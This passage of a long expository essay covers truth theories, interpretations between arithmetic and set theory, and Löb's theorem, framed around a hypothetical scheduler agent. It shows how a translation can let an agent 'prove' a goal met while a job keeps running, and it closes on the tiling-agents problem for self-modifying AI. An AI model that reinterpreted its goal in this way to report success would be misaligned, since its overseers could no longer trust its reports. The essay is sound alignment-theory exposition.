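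The rule is sound for someone who accepts arbitrary sets of numbers, because the axioms hold whatever set P stands for, provided we interpret Tr accordingly. A theorem about P alone therefore holds of every set, including the one ψ defines. The predicativist cannot use this argument, because it assumes that ψ defines a set. Weaver's objection counts against the closure as an account of predicative reasoning, but it gives no reason to doubt the closure's theorems about the scheduler's jobs.

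### Unfolding

According to Strahm (2016), *Unfolding schematic systems*, Feferman came to think that the closure had "an air of artificiality". The axioms for truth may be less evident than those of arithmetic, and we can state them only after coding sentences as numbers. In 1996 Feferman proposed *unfolding* instead. He asked which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, someone should accept if they accept a given theory.

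The main example starts from a theory with only 0, the next number, the previous number and induction for P. It has no addition. Unfolding adds *operations*, which are like programs: they can take other operations as inputs, and they may never return a value. The laws for operations provide one that satisfies

add(x, 0) = x
add(x, y′) = add(x, y)′

but they do not guarantee that it always returns a number. To prove this, we put "add(x, y) is a number" for P(y) in the induction axiom. The value at 0 is x, and if the value at y is a number, so is the next one. The language thus gains a new operation, and the substitution rule shows that the operation works. We can add multiplication in the same way, and another use of the rule gives PA's whole list of induction axioms.

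Further steps make predicates into objects that operations can build:

| What the unfolding contains | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| operations | PA |
| also predicates, combined by "not", "and" and "for every number" | ramified analysis at finite levels |
| also *join*, which combines an infinite sequence of predicates into one | ramified analysis below Γ₀ |

Join takes an operation that returns a predicate for each number n, and forms the predicate that holds of a pair (n, z) when the nth predicate holds of z. This lets the theory combine infinitely many levels into one predicate and build further levels from it.

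The strength of an unfolding depends on the starting theory. Strahm describes a version of finitary arithmetic in which statements may use "and", "or" and "there is", but not "for all". Its full unfolding is as strong as primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. Adding a rule that allows induction along orderings already proved well-founded raises the unfolding's strength to that of PA. An agent that accepts only finitary reasoning would therefore need a further principle to reach PA by unfolding.

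Weaver objected that unfolding uses an operator that finds the *smallest* solution of a recursive definition, and that anyone who accepts this operator should also accept theories well beyond Γ₀. The objection applies to Feferman's original version. The version Strahm presents does not require the solution to be the smallest, although it keeps the substitution rule.

### Calling the closure's own theorems true

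The scheduler introduced Tr to state that PA is sound. Suppose it now adds the corresponding claim for KF, "every theorem of KF is true". KF uses ordinary logic, so it proves "L or not L". This sentence is then true by the new axiom, so L must be true or false by the table. But L is true exactly when it is false, so it is both. This is a contradiction if KF includes the axiom that no sentence is both. Without that axiom, the scheduler has to count both L and its negation as true.

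The same argument applies to every sentence A. Since KF proves "A or not A", A must be true or false, and the gaps in Kripke's construction disappear. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, discuss an argument by Martin Fischer, Leon Horsten and Carlo Nicolai that a trustworthy theory of truth should at least be consistent with the claim that it is sound. Both FS and KF fail this standard.

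FS's failure is more serious than KF's because FS conflicts even with uniform reflection. KF is compatible with uniform reflection, since Kripke's construction gives Tr a meaning under which all of KF's theorems hold over the ordinary numbers. The scheduler can therefore add uniform reflection for KF and rely on whatever KF proves about its jobs, but it cannot express KF's soundness by calling all of KF's theorems true.

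Still, a theory of truth that proves untrue sentences is hard to accept as an account of truth. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) takes up William Reinhardt's suggestion that we treat KF as an instrument, as Hilbert treated his ideal additions, and accept only the sentences that KF proves to be true. Others have changed the logic. The theory PKF uses Kripke's weaker logic, in which "L or not L" is not a theorem, for its own proofs as well as for the sentences it proves true. This removes the mismatch between the two, but PKF is much weaker than KF, even in arithmetic.

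The lost strength can be recovered. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) starts from a theory of truth in a nonclassical logic and recovers more levels of truth each time it adds a reflection principle. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) uses a different one, HYPE, and obtains a theory as strong as Feferman's schematic closure.

Brocci and Leigh keep ordinary logic and restrict the axioms. They require Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A only when A is *positive*, meaning that Tr occurs in it only under an even number of negations. This excludes the liar, in which Tr occurs under one negation. The axioms do not govern the truth of non-positive sentences, so the scheduler can count "L or not L" as true without deciding which half is true. Without induction for Tr, the theory is model-conservative over PA, unlike the compositional axioms. Adding that induction gives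 it the same arithmetical theorems as KF.

These axioms do not determine whether the *truth-teller*, "this sentence is true", is true. If we begin with no true sentences, Kripke's construction never makes it true, but larger collections of sentences that include it also satisfy the axioms. Brocci and Leigh single out the smallest collection by allowing a branch of a proof to return to an earlier line, under a condition that makes these loops behave like induction. The resulting theory has the same arithmetical theorems as ID₁, which can define the smallest collection closed under given rules and is stronger than every theory below Γ₀.

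### Closing the closure again

The schematic closure of PA is itself a theory, so the scheduler might want to apply the construction to it. Weaver reports that Feferman thought this would "vitiate the informal idea" of partial truth. In Kripke's construction, L never receives a truth value, but to build a second truth word on top of the first, the scheduler has to treat "L is true" as an ordinary statement with a definite answer.

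Ketland asked why one should not repeat the construction anyway. In *Proof "from the book"*, Koskensilta (2004) replied that the closure of the closure is generally stronger than what one gets by repeating reflection autonomously, and that it depends on further commitments about truth. Koskensilta therefore found it implausible that anyone who accepts PA has implicitly accepted this second closure, but added that if a step always leads from correct theories to correct theories, one may repeat it along any ordering one recognizes as well-founded.

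The formal work raises no obstacle to this. Chow (2012), in *Kripke's outline of a theory of truth*, quotes Kentaro Fujimoto's history of that work. Gerhard Jäger and colleagues introduced transfinite iterations of Kripke–Feferman truth, and Strahm determined the strength of the autonomous version. Fujimoto's own *Autonomous progression and transfinite iteration of self-applicable truth* (2011) extends their results to other systems. Weaver (2022), in *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates*, goes beyond Γ₀ with hierarchies of truth predicates that never apply to themselves. He revisits his earlier paper, where Asger Ipsen had found an error in the proof of an important lemma, though the lemma itself is correct.

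Weaver's main challenge to Feferman does not need a second truth word. A computer can list the sentences that the schematic closure proves to be true. Consider the statement:

> Every sentence that the closure proves to be true is true.

The closure does not prove this claim, but Weaver argues that anyone who accepts the closure should accept the claim too. The claim uses the same partial notion of truth as before, so Feferman's reason for not repeating the construction does not apply to it. It also does not cause the collapse that followed from calling every theorem true. The closure proves "L or not L" but does not prove that this sentence is true, so the sentence is not on the list.

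The new statement also lets the scheduler go past Γ₀. The closure proves induction up to each γₙ by a uniform method, so it can verify that all these results are on the list. The new statement implies that they are all true, and induction up to Γ₀ follows, much as uniform reflection turned separate proofs about Goodstein sequences into a general one. Whether accepting PA already commits an agent to this statement is open to dispute, but an agent that trusts the closure has no good reason to refuse it.

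## When a translation keeps the theorems but changes the meaning

The scheduler's goals have remained the same sentences despite everything it has added so far, but they change if it replaces its vocabulary. The language of set theory has only = and ∈ ("is a member of"), so a scheduler that moves from PA to set theory can't state that every job finishes until it has translated that sentence.

Logicians require such a translation, at a minimum, to carry theorems to theorems. Joosten (2016) gives the definition in *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*. To translate from a theory U into a theory V, we choose a formula δ(x) of V's language that picks out the objects the translated sentences will be about. We also choose a formula of V's language to replace each basic relation of U. "Not", "and" and "or" stay as they are. "For all x" becomes "for all x such that δ(x)",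 and "there is an x such that" becomes "there is an x such that δ(x) and". The translation is an *interpretation* of U in V if V proves the translation of every axiom of U. V then proves the translation of every theorem of U, because we can translate a proof line by line and fill in a few routine steps.

### Arithmetic inside set theory

ZF has no numbers, but some of its sets can serve as numbers. In John von Neumann's version, 0 is the empty set ∅, and the next number after x is x ∪ {x}, the set x with x itself added as a member. So 1 is {∅}, 2 is {∅, {∅}}, and every number is the set of all smaller numbers. The axioms of ZF imply that there is a smallest set, called ω, that contains ∅ and contains x ∪ {x} whenever it contains x. The formula δ(x) is x ∈ ω. The translation of y = x′ is y = x ∪ {x}. For x + y = z, it is "there is a function on the numbers up to y that has the value x at 0,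 goes up by one number at each step, and has the value z at y." Multiplication is translated in the same way, as repeated addition.

We can now translate the completion goal, ∀n ∃t Done(n, t). The quantifier ∀n becomes "for all n, if n ∈ ω, then", and ∃t becomes "there is a t such that t ∈ ω and". Done(n, t) abbreviates a long arithmetical formula. Treating its quantifiers and symbols in the same way gives a formula Done*(n, t) of set theory, and the whole goal becomes

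∀n (n ∈ ω → ∃t (t ∈ ω ∧ Done*(n, t)))

PA's induction axioms become theorems when translated into ZF because ω is the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. If a property holds of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then the members of ω with that property form such a set, so they include all of ω. ZF also proves the translations of some sentences that PA can't prove, such as the completion goal for the Goodstein queue.

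Ernst Zermelo used different sets from von Neumann's, with {x} as the number after x, so that 2 is {{∅}}. ZF can match his numbers with von Neumann's one by one, so it proves that every arithmetical sentence has the same truth value under either translation. The scheduler can therefore use either one.

### A sound theory and a changed goal

Other translations are not so harmless. In 1960 Solomon Feferman proved that PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA). Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization* that Per Lindström pointed out a much shorter proof in 1996.

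We write T for PA + ¬Con(PA). Lindström's proof uses the fact that a consistent theory has a model. PA can describe how to build one for any theory S, assuming that S is consistent. We go through all the sentences in order and accept each one that is consistent with S and those already accepted. Whenever we accept a sentence of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", we add a name for such an x. The names serve as the model's objects, and the accepted sentences are the ones true in it. Names are strings, so numbers can code them, and arithmetical formulas can describe the whole model.

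PA also proves that if PA is consistent, so is T. Lindström's translation, which we can call K, therefore says what a "number" is in two cases:

- If PA is consistent, the "numbers" are the objects of the model of T.
- If PA is inconsistent, the "numbers" are simply the numbers.

PA does not decide which case holds, but it proves that T's axioms are true in both. If PA is inconsistent, for example, then ¬Con(PA) is true of the numbers themselves. So K interprets T in PA.

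Since T contains PA, K also translates PA into itself, carrying every theorem of PA to a theorem of PA. In the earlier queue, job 7 searches for a contradiction in PA. T proves the completion goal for this queue, so PA proves the goal's translation. PA is sound, so the translated goal is true even though job 7 never finishes.

PA is in fact consistent, so the "steps" in the translated goal are names in a model of T, where job 7 "finishes" only after all the ordinary steps. Adding ¬Con(PA) to PA gave the scheduler a theory that proved a false statement about its old goal, whereas here the theory proves a true statement about a different goal. A scheduler that used K would have a proof in a sound theory that it had succeeded, while job 7 kept running.

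(Feferman's original proof relied on a cautious description of PA's axioms, which counts an axiom only if all the axioms up to that point are consistent. PA proves that the axioms fitting this description are consistent, and since PA is consistent, they are exactly PA's axioms. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, which requires a description that corresponds to a mechanical way of listing the axioms.)

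### What any interpretation preserves

K leaves some things unchanged. Joosten explains how to compare, within PA, the original numbers with those of any interpretation. Let f send 0 to the interpretation's 0, and send x + 1 to the interpretation's next number after f(x). By induction, f has a value for every number and preserves addition and multiplication, and anything below f(x) in the new ordering is f of some number smaller than x. So the new numbers begin with a copy of the old ones, possibly followed by extra numbers. If a computer can check whether a condition holds of a number, then the condition holds of n exactly when its translation holds of f(n).

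If the translated store goal is true, the original is true too, because the translated goal is that no job corrupts the store at any new step, and the new steps include copies of all the old ones. So a theory containing PA that PA can interpret has no Π1 theorems beyond PA's own. *Extensional Independence* (2025) notes that the converse also holds, so for theories containing PA, one interprets another exactly when it proves all the other's Π1 theorems.

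This protects the scheduler only against false assurance. Suppose job 7 would corrupt the store if it finished. The store is safe because job 7 never finishes, but PA proves that the store goal fails under K. A scheduler that relied on the translation might shut job 7 down for no reason.

K makes a false completion goal true. A translation can also make a true one false if it uses a model of PA, which ZF can construct, in which some extra job in the Goodstein queue never finishes. The settling goal has both problems even for a single job, because a record that never settles during the ordinary steps may settle after them, and one that settled long ago may change again after them.

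### Faithful translations

An interpretation of U in V is *faithful* if V proves the translation of a sentence only when U proves the sentence itself. The simplest case is a conservative extension, where every old sentence is its own translation. K is not faithful as a translation of PA, because PA proves the translated completion goal but not the original.

The outcome is different for a scheduler that starts with T. *On inclusions between quantified provability logics* (2021) reports a test that Lindström proved for consistent theories containing PA. V faithfully interprets U exactly when V proves every Π1 theorem of U and U proves every theorem of V of the form "there is an x such that P(x)", where a computer can check P. Both conditions hold when U is T and V is PA, so the scheduler could move from T to PA by a faithful translation. "Job 7 finishes" would then change from a false belief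 about the machine into a truth about something else. Each sentence would be provable after translation exactly when it was provable before, so the theorems would not reveal the change.

Faithfulness also excludes translations that the scheduler should want. Von Neumann's translation of PA into ZF is not faithful, because ZF proves the translations of Con(PA) and the Goodstein goal, which PA cannot prove. The scheduler would move to ZF in order to prove such statements.

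### Coming back to the starting point

We can instead ask whether a translation can be undone. PA and T interpret each other, since T contains PA, but this doesn't guarantee that we can undo the translation. If we start with the ordinary numbers, use K to define a model of T, and read that as a model of PA, we end up with nonstandard numbers. Freire and Hamkins (2020), in *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories*, explain that with mutual interpretation alone, the structure at the end of such a round trip may not even satisfy the same sentences as the original.

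*Bi-interpretation* also requires each theory to define a one-to-one match between its own objects and those at the end of the round trip, and to prove that the match preserves all the basic relations. Every sentence is then provably equivalent to its round-trip translation.

For example, PA is bi-interpretable with a theory of finite sets. Each number m stands for a set, and the positions of the 1s in m's binary form, counting from 0 on the right, are the numbers of that set's members. Since 11 is 1011 in binary, it stands for the set whose members are the sets numbered 0, 1 and 3. These sets include von Neumann's numbers. The empty set has number 0, {∅} has number 1, {∅, {∅}} has number 3, and the set of those three has number 11. The round trip therefore sends 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 3, 11, and in general, if it sends n to e, it sends n + 1 to e + 2^e. PA can define this match and prove that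 it works. Enayat (2017), in *Variations on a Visserian Theme*, reports that the two theories are not bi-interpretable unless the set theory has an axiom stating that every set is a subset of some set that contains all the members of its own members.

Albert Visser proved that if two theories in PA's language both contain PA and are bi-interpretable, then they have the same theorems. So PA and T are not bi-interpretable. Enayat gives a short proof of Visser's result based on the function f. Suppose a model M of PA defines another model N, N defines a third model M*, and M can define an exact match between itself and M*. M's numbers fit onto an initial stretch of N's, and N's onto an initial stretch of M*'s. If either stretch left out some numbers, M's numbers would fit onto only part of M*'s. Since M* matches M, M could then define an initial stretch of its own numbers that contains 0 and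 the next number after each of its members, but not every number. Induction rules this out, so N is an exact copy of M.

As Glazer and Meadows (2026) explain in *Loose Inductive Set Theories*, Visser's theorem rules out a rival way of understanding 0, "next", + and × that satisfies PA's axioms, disagrees with ours about some sentence, and is just as good at recovering our way as ours is at recovering it. They show that some weak set theories do have such rivals. In their first example, a model defines a larger universe with one new set of numbers in it, and the larger universe defines a copy of the original. Enayat proved that ordinary ZF has no such rivals.

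Requiring bi-interpretability keeps the scheduler's theory from getting much stronger. PA can't even interpret ZF, because ZF proves Con(PA), and if PA interpreted ZF, the argument about Π1 sentences would make Con(PA) a theorem of PA.

### The same objects, or only a copy

Translating job numbers into binary turns job 3 into job 11. The copy has the same structure as the original, but if the labels on the machine don't change, a command to stop "job 11" stops the wrong job. *Definitional equivalence* avoids this because, as *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart* (2025) explains informally, translating into the other theory and back must return exactly the original, whereas bi-interpretation may return a copy. Equivalently, some third theory extends both by definitions alone.

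In practice the difference is often small. *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy* (Friedman and Visser, 2025) concerns theories that can code finite sequences of their own objects. Two such theories are definitionally equivalent if they are bi-interpretable by translations that represent each object by a single object and leave "=" unchanged. PA and the theory of finite sets also meet this stronger standard, with better-chosen translations.

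But words can change meaning even when translating there and back restores every sentence. Glazer and Meadows mention one relation known only to hold between everything and itself, and another known only never to hold between a thing and itself. We can define each from the other by adding or removing the cases where a thing is related to itself. A translation can also turn a goal into its opposite. Suppose "Corrupts" were an undefined word for a physical event, and the scheduler had no axioms about it beyond induction. If we translate Corrupts(n, t) as ¬Corrupts(n, t) and leave everything else alone, theorems go to theorems and translating twice restores every sentence, so this is a definitional equivalence of the theory with itself. But it turns "no job ever corrupts the store" into "every job corrupts the store at every step".

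A translation that keeps the theorems can't change the meaning of a goal in the language of PA, because Enayat's argument shows that any such translation of PA into itself is equivalent to leaving the sentences unchanged. To keep its meaning, a goal about physical events needs axioms that connect its words to other things, or a check that doesn't depend on the theory.

### Keeping the old numbers

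The most direct way to protect an arithmetical goal is to require that the translated theory have the same numbers, addition and multiplication as the theory it is translated into. *Indiscernibles and satisfaction classes in arithmetic* (2022) calls such a translation an *ω-interpretation*. The translation of ACA into the theory of compositional truth was an ω-interpretation because it changed only the sets, but K is not one. This requirement doesn't limit the strength of the new theory, so the scheduler can still learn new things about its jobs.

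Keeping the numbers fixed does not ensure that the new theory is right. The move from PA to PA + ¬Con(PA) leaves every number unchanged but adds a false axiom. If the new theory is ZF, the scheduler has no numbers to keep until it chooses a translation, and to choose one it needs some way to recognize the right numbers among all the sets that satisfy PA's axioms.

### Induction for words not yet invented

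We can show in ZF what is wrong with K. The K-numbers that are f(n) for some ordinary n include K's 0 and the next K-number after each of them, but not the step at which job 7 "finishes". Induction therefore fails for the property of being f(n) for some ordinary n. The K-numbers still satisfy all of PA's induction axioms, because PA's vocabulary, applied to the K-numbers, cannot express this property.

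So it matters whether the scheduler understands induction as a fixed list of axioms or as an *open-ended schema*, which also covers every formula it may later be able to state. Suppose it has a name c for a step and learns a new word, Ordinary, with these axioms:

Ordinary(0)
∀x (Ordinary(x) → Ordinary(x′))
¬Ordinary(c)

The axioms are consistent if induction covers only the old language, because c can name an extra element of a nonstandard model. If induction also covers the new word, the first two axioms imply that everything is ordinary, which contradicts the third.

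Extending induction to formulas containing Tr, which yielded many new theorems about arithmetic, was one use of an open-ended schema. The substitution rule in Feferman's schematic closure was another. Koellner (2008) holds in *On Reflection Principles* that the conception of number behind PA justifies induction for any meaningful extension of the language. On that view, a scheduler with only a fixed list of induction axioms has an incomplete record of what it means by "number".

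With an open-ended induction schema, the scheduler can test the proposed new numbers before it gives up its old vocabulary. It can put the old and new words into one language and check whether the new numbers satisfy induction for all the formulas of that language. Unlike K's numbers, von Neumann's pass this test.

### Kurt and Michael

The philosopher Charles Parsons used open-ended induction to argue that two people who accept it must mean the same thing by "number". He imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael, each with his own word for "number", his own 0 and his own "next". Each learns the other's words and lets induction apply to them. Kurt defines a function φ that sends his 0 to Michael's 0, and sends the next number after x to Michael's next number after φ(x). Induction on Kurt's numbers shows that φ never takes the same value twice, and induction on Michael's shows that every one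 of his numbers is a value of φ. The two series therefore have the same structure, so Kurt and Michael can't both be right if they disagree about an arithmetical sentence.

This is an argument from *internal categoricity*, in which the speakers prove within their own language that their numbers match, without discussing models. Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, find a gap in it. Kurt has to define φ with a formula, and the combined axioms for 0 and "next" don't provide one, even with induction for the joint vocabulary. They show this by comparing two structures. One consists of two separate copies of the ordinary numbers, and the other of an ordinary copy and a nonstandard one. The same sentences of the joint language are true in both, so a formula that defined a match in the first would also define one in the second, where none exists.

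Väänänen had found a way to close the gap by adding a third copy of PA whose numbers include both Kurt's and Michael's, with induction for all the vocabularies together. Its numbers can code finite lists, and φ(x) = y then means that some list matches Kurt's numbers up to x with Michael's up to y. But Maddy and Väänänen point out that Kurt is no longer arguing only from his own point of view. In another version of the theorem, the third copy is unnecessary if Kurt's and Michael's numbers are the same objects, perhaps in a different order, but Kurt has no obvious way to know that in advance.

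Hartry Field raised a different doubt, asking why Kurt may assume that Michael's induction covers words that Kurt introduced. Field and others also think that open-ended induction is a weak form of quantification over all sets of numbers, so that anyone who doubts that "all sets of numbers" has a definite meaning should doubt the schema too. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, add that the theorem is only a sentence in the speakers' language and does not mention what words refer to. They conclude that it can show at most that Kurt and Michael share a practice. The proof also works if the background numbers are nonstandard, in which case Kurt's and Michael's numbers match each other but are nonstandard too.

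A guarantee that the numbers match is very useful to the scheduler, which wants "finishes" to mean the same after the change as before. It can write the new theory so that induction covers both vocabularies, and Field's question about Michael hardly arises when one agent sets the axioms for both sides. The guarantee does not show that the scheduler's original numbers were ordinary, but the change does not make that problem worse.

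Button and Walsh object to settling this further question with Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 theorem that no nonstandard model of PA has computable addition and multiplication. The theorem implies, for instance, that a computer could not carry out K's addition. But "computable" means that a program gives its answer after finitely many steps, and they argue that we would need to understand that without already relying on the natural numbers. An adding circuit in the scheduler's machine would not help much either, since it will only ever add finitely many pairs of numbers.

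There is also some evidence that people conceive of number differently. Maddy and Väänänen describe experiments in which Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez showed students a diagram proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and asked whether the claim might fail for some large number. Of the students who had understood the claim and applied it to nearby cases, only a third of those with training in proofs ruled this out, and fewer than a tenth of the others did. The results are preliminary, and doubting a claim about very large numbers is not the same as believing in nonstandard ones. Still, someone who gives an agent the goal "every job finishes" may not have a settled view of what induction covers.

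### Arithmetical pluralism

Some philosophers doubt that there is a single correct arithmetic. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, separates two versions of this view. On the first, PA + A and PA + ¬A may be equally well justified within a single language. The second, which Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman defend, is about truth. They hold that the rules for using a language determine which of its sentences are true, so PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) can each be true in its own language, as long as each plays the role of arithmetic.

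Cheng argues that internal categoricity refutes neither version of pluralism, because it does not address justification and it requires combining the two languages, a step Picollo and Waxman need not accept. Cheng still rejects pluralism about Con(PA), arguing that mathematical practice gives good reasons to accept Con(PA), but finds the question much harder for arithmetical sentences whose proofs need very large infinite sets.

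Pluralism about truth would not help the scheduler change languages safely. Even if "job 7 finishes" is true in the language of PA + ¬Con(PA), it is false in the language in which the scheduler received its goal, and job 7 will never stop running on the machine. If truth depends on the language, the scheduler has even more reason to check that a translation preserves the meaning of its goal.

### Goals in larger universes of sets

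Once the scheduler reasons in set theory, it may come to believe that more sets exist than it did before. This can change a goal's truth value, depending on what the goal quantifies over.

A model of ZF is *well-founded* if it has no infinite sequence of sets, each a member of the one before. In a well-founded model, von Neumann's numbers are the ordinary ones, because an extra, or nonstandard, number would contain the number just below it, which would contain the one below that, and so on forever. All well-founded models therefore agree about the store, completion and settling goals, however many other sets they contain. But every consistent first-order theory extending ZF has models that are not well-founded. If ZF is consistent, so is ZF + ¬Con(ZF), and all the models of that theory have nonstandard numbers.

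Goals can also quantify over endless streams of user requests, and we can code each stream as a set of numbers. For example, "Whatever requests arrive, every job finishes" is one quantifier over streams followed by an arithmetical condition. Mostowski proved that well-founded models agree about such goals too.

Joseph Shoenfield extended this to statements with two quantifiers over sets of numbers followed by an arithmetical condition, such as "for every stream of requests there is a stream of responses such that …". His theorem applies to universes with the same ordinals, so it covers *forcing*, Paul Cohen's method of enlarging a model of set theory by adding a new set and everything we can build from it. Shoenfield's proof resembles the way we turned the settling goal into an ordering of finite attempts. It arranges attempts to find a counterexample into a tree labelled with ordinals. If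 no attempt can continue forever, we can rank the attempts by ordinals, and the ranking remains correct however many new sets of numbers appear. Koellner notes that we can therefore prove a statement of this kind by using forcing to show that it is consistent, because forcing can make it true only if it was true already.

Forcing can change whether some statements with three quantifiers over sets of numbers are true. Koellner reports that an axiom that forcing cannot undo protects such statements from forcing exactly when it implies that every set has a *sharp*, an object whose existence ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) does not prove. So adopting a stronger theory can also make more of an agent's goals stable.

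| Goal | What it quantifies over | What could change its truth value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store, completion, settling | numbers | only a universe that is not well-founded |
| Whatever requests arrive, every job finishes | one stream, then numbers | only a universe that is not well-founded |
| For every stream of requests there is a suitable stream of responses | two streams, then numbers | a change in the ordinals, but not forcing |
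| The same with a third quantifier over streams | three streams, then numbers | forcing, unless every set has a sharp |
| Rank all streams with only countably many ahead of each | sets of streams | forcing |

The ranking goal in the last row requires an order of priority on all possible streams. Every nonempty collection of streams must have a first member, and it must be possible to number the streams ahead of any given one 0, 1, 2 and so on. In ZFC, such a ranking exists exactly when the *continuum hypothesis* is true. The hypothesis is that any infinite collection of sets of numbers can be matched one to one either with the numbers or with all the sets of numbers. ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. Forcing can add so many new sets of numbers that no such ranking exists, or it can add a ranking where there was none. In both cases, the scheduler's numbers and ordinals, and every job on its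 machine, stay the same.

Georg Kreisel argued that the continuum hypothesis is nevertheless definitely true or definitely false. Zermelo had proved that if we interpret "all subsets" in full, any two universes of sets agree as far as they both go, and both go far enough to settle the hypothesis. Andrzej Mostowski replied in effect that "all subsets" is itself a set-theoretic notion, so it is no more definite than the rest of set theory. Vann McGee later gave an internal version of the argument, like Parsons's for numbers, but it assumes that both speakers are quantifying over absolutely everything, and neither can easily check that the other is. If Mostowski was right, a scheduler with the ranking goal has no definite goal to preserve until someone specifies which sets of numbers count as streams.

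## Why an agent cannot prove that an equally strong successor is right

Even if a scheduler's goals have a fixed meaning, it has to be sure that a better program will pursue them correctly before it hands its machine over to that program. The same is true when it rewrites its own code, since the result is in effect a new program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on without end.

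### The step the parent cannot take

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents take an action only after proving that it serves the goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, has a similar rule. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), the machine may rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search has found a proof in favour of the change. Such a rule causes difficulty when the action is to build another agent with the same rule.

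Suppose the scheduler and its proposed successor both reason in PA. Write G for the goal and Do(b) for "the successor does b". The scheduler wants to prove that whatever the successor does, G will hold. It can argue as follows:

1. The successor does b only if PA proves Do(b) → G. (The scheduler can establish this by reading the successor's code.)
2. Suppose the successor does some action b.
3. Then PA proves Do(b) → G.
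4. Therefore Do(b) → G.
5. Therefore G.

Step 4 goes from "PA proves it" to "it is true", which requires

Prov_PA(⌜Do(b) → G⌝) → (Do(b) → G)

The scheduler needs this for actions it can't foresee. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it would have little use for a cleverer one. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about such a successor *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015).

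A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the successor is able to wipe the store, which counts as corrupting it, and will do so if it finds a PA-proof that the store would stay safe. Write W for "the successor wipes the store". PA proves that wiping corrupts the store, so "if W, the store stays safe" is equivalent to ¬W. The successor therefore wipes the store exactly when PA proves that it doesn't:

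W ↔ Prov_PA(⌜¬W⌝)

If PA proved ¬W, the statement that the successor never wipes the store, the successor would find the proof and wipe the store. PA can verify a finite run of a program, so it would also prove W and be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the successor never finds such a proof and never wipes the store. But the scheduler can't prove this, because its proof would be a PA proof of ¬W. In PA, ¬W is equivalent to Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that wiping the store is harmless, and the scheduler can't rule this out.

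### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem shows that step 4 fails in general. Its proof uses three facts about any theory T that contains PA. We write □A for Prov_T(⌜A⌝).

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

The first holds because PA can check any actual proof. The second holds because we can combine a proof of A → B with a proof of A to get a proof of B. The third holds because T can prove the first.

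Suppose T proves □A → A. The method that produced the liar sentence also gives a sentence Q for which T proves Q ↔ (□Q → A). In effect, Q is "if this sentence is provable, then A". T can now prove each of these lines:

1. Q → (□Q → A), by the choice of Q.
2. □(Q → (□Q → A)), by the first fact.
3. □Q → □(□Q → A), by the second fact.
4. □Q → (□□Q → □A), by the second fact again.
5. □Q → □A, by line 4 and the third fact.
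6. □Q → A, by line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
7. Q, by line 6 and the choice of Q.
8. □Q, by line 7 and the first fact.
9. A, by lines 6 and 8.

So T proves A, as the theorem states.

The scheduler needs step 4 for all actions at once, but Löb's theorem applies to this general form too. Write φ(b) for Do(b) → G, and suppose PA proves ∀b (□φ(b) → φ(b)). A proof of ∀b φ(b) gives a proof of each φ(b), so PA also proves □∀b φ(b) → ∀b φ(b). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ∀b φ(b). The scheduler can therefore justify step 4 only if PA already proves that whatever the successor does serves the goal, which is what step 4 was meant to establish.

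The proof depends only on the three facts and on self-reference, so it applies to ideas other than provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely, assume all three facts. Logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true. If □A means "the agent knows A", this is □A → A for every A. Once the language allows sentences like Q, it follows that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. Logics of belief usually add only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but this is □A → A where A is 0 = 1, and that case is enough to make the agent believe everything.

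### Trust runs only downward

A parent can still certify a successor whose theory is weaker. Let the progression start from T₀ = PA, with each later theory adding uniform reflection for the one before it. A scheduler that reasons in T₃ can then take step 4 for a successor that reasons in T₂, which can do the same for one in T₁, which can do it for one in PA. Each replacement loses theorems. For example, the move from T₁ to PA loses the theorem that every job in the Goodstein queue finishes.

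Starting from a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain of successors. A scheduler in T_ω can certify a successor in T_n for any number n, but it has to pick a particular n, and the successor then has only n steps left before it reaches PA. Descending sequences of ordinals always end, so the chain ends whatever stage it starts from.

An agent can't prove that a stronger theory is right either. Suppose U is a stronger theory and PA can verify that U contains PA, so that every proof in PA is also a proof in U. If PA proved "if U proves A, then A", it would also prove "if PA proves A, then A", and so, by Löb's theorem, A itself. The scheduler therefore cannot certify a move from PA to PA + RFN(PA), or to ZF, except for conclusions it could already reach. The same holds for ACA₀, even though it is a conservative extension of PA. PA proves that anything ACA₀ proves about the jobs is also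 provable in PA, but to act on this, the scheduler would still have to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

Some recent work on self-improving AI avoids the obstacle by addressing an easier problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* restricts the agent to finitely many proposals and bounded evaluation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system cannot fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a bounded period.

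Limiting the length of proofs helps. For any fixed N, PA proves "if A has a PA-proof of at most N symbols, then A", because there are only finitely many proofs to check. But the proof of this assurance can be long. Andrew Critch worked out a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length in 2016. Keeping track of lengths in the argument above shows that when the assurance has a proof much shorter than N, A itself has a proof that is not much longer than the assurance's. For a sentence that is hard to prove, the parent therefore saves little work by certifying the successor's proof in advance.

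### A successor that only proves theorems

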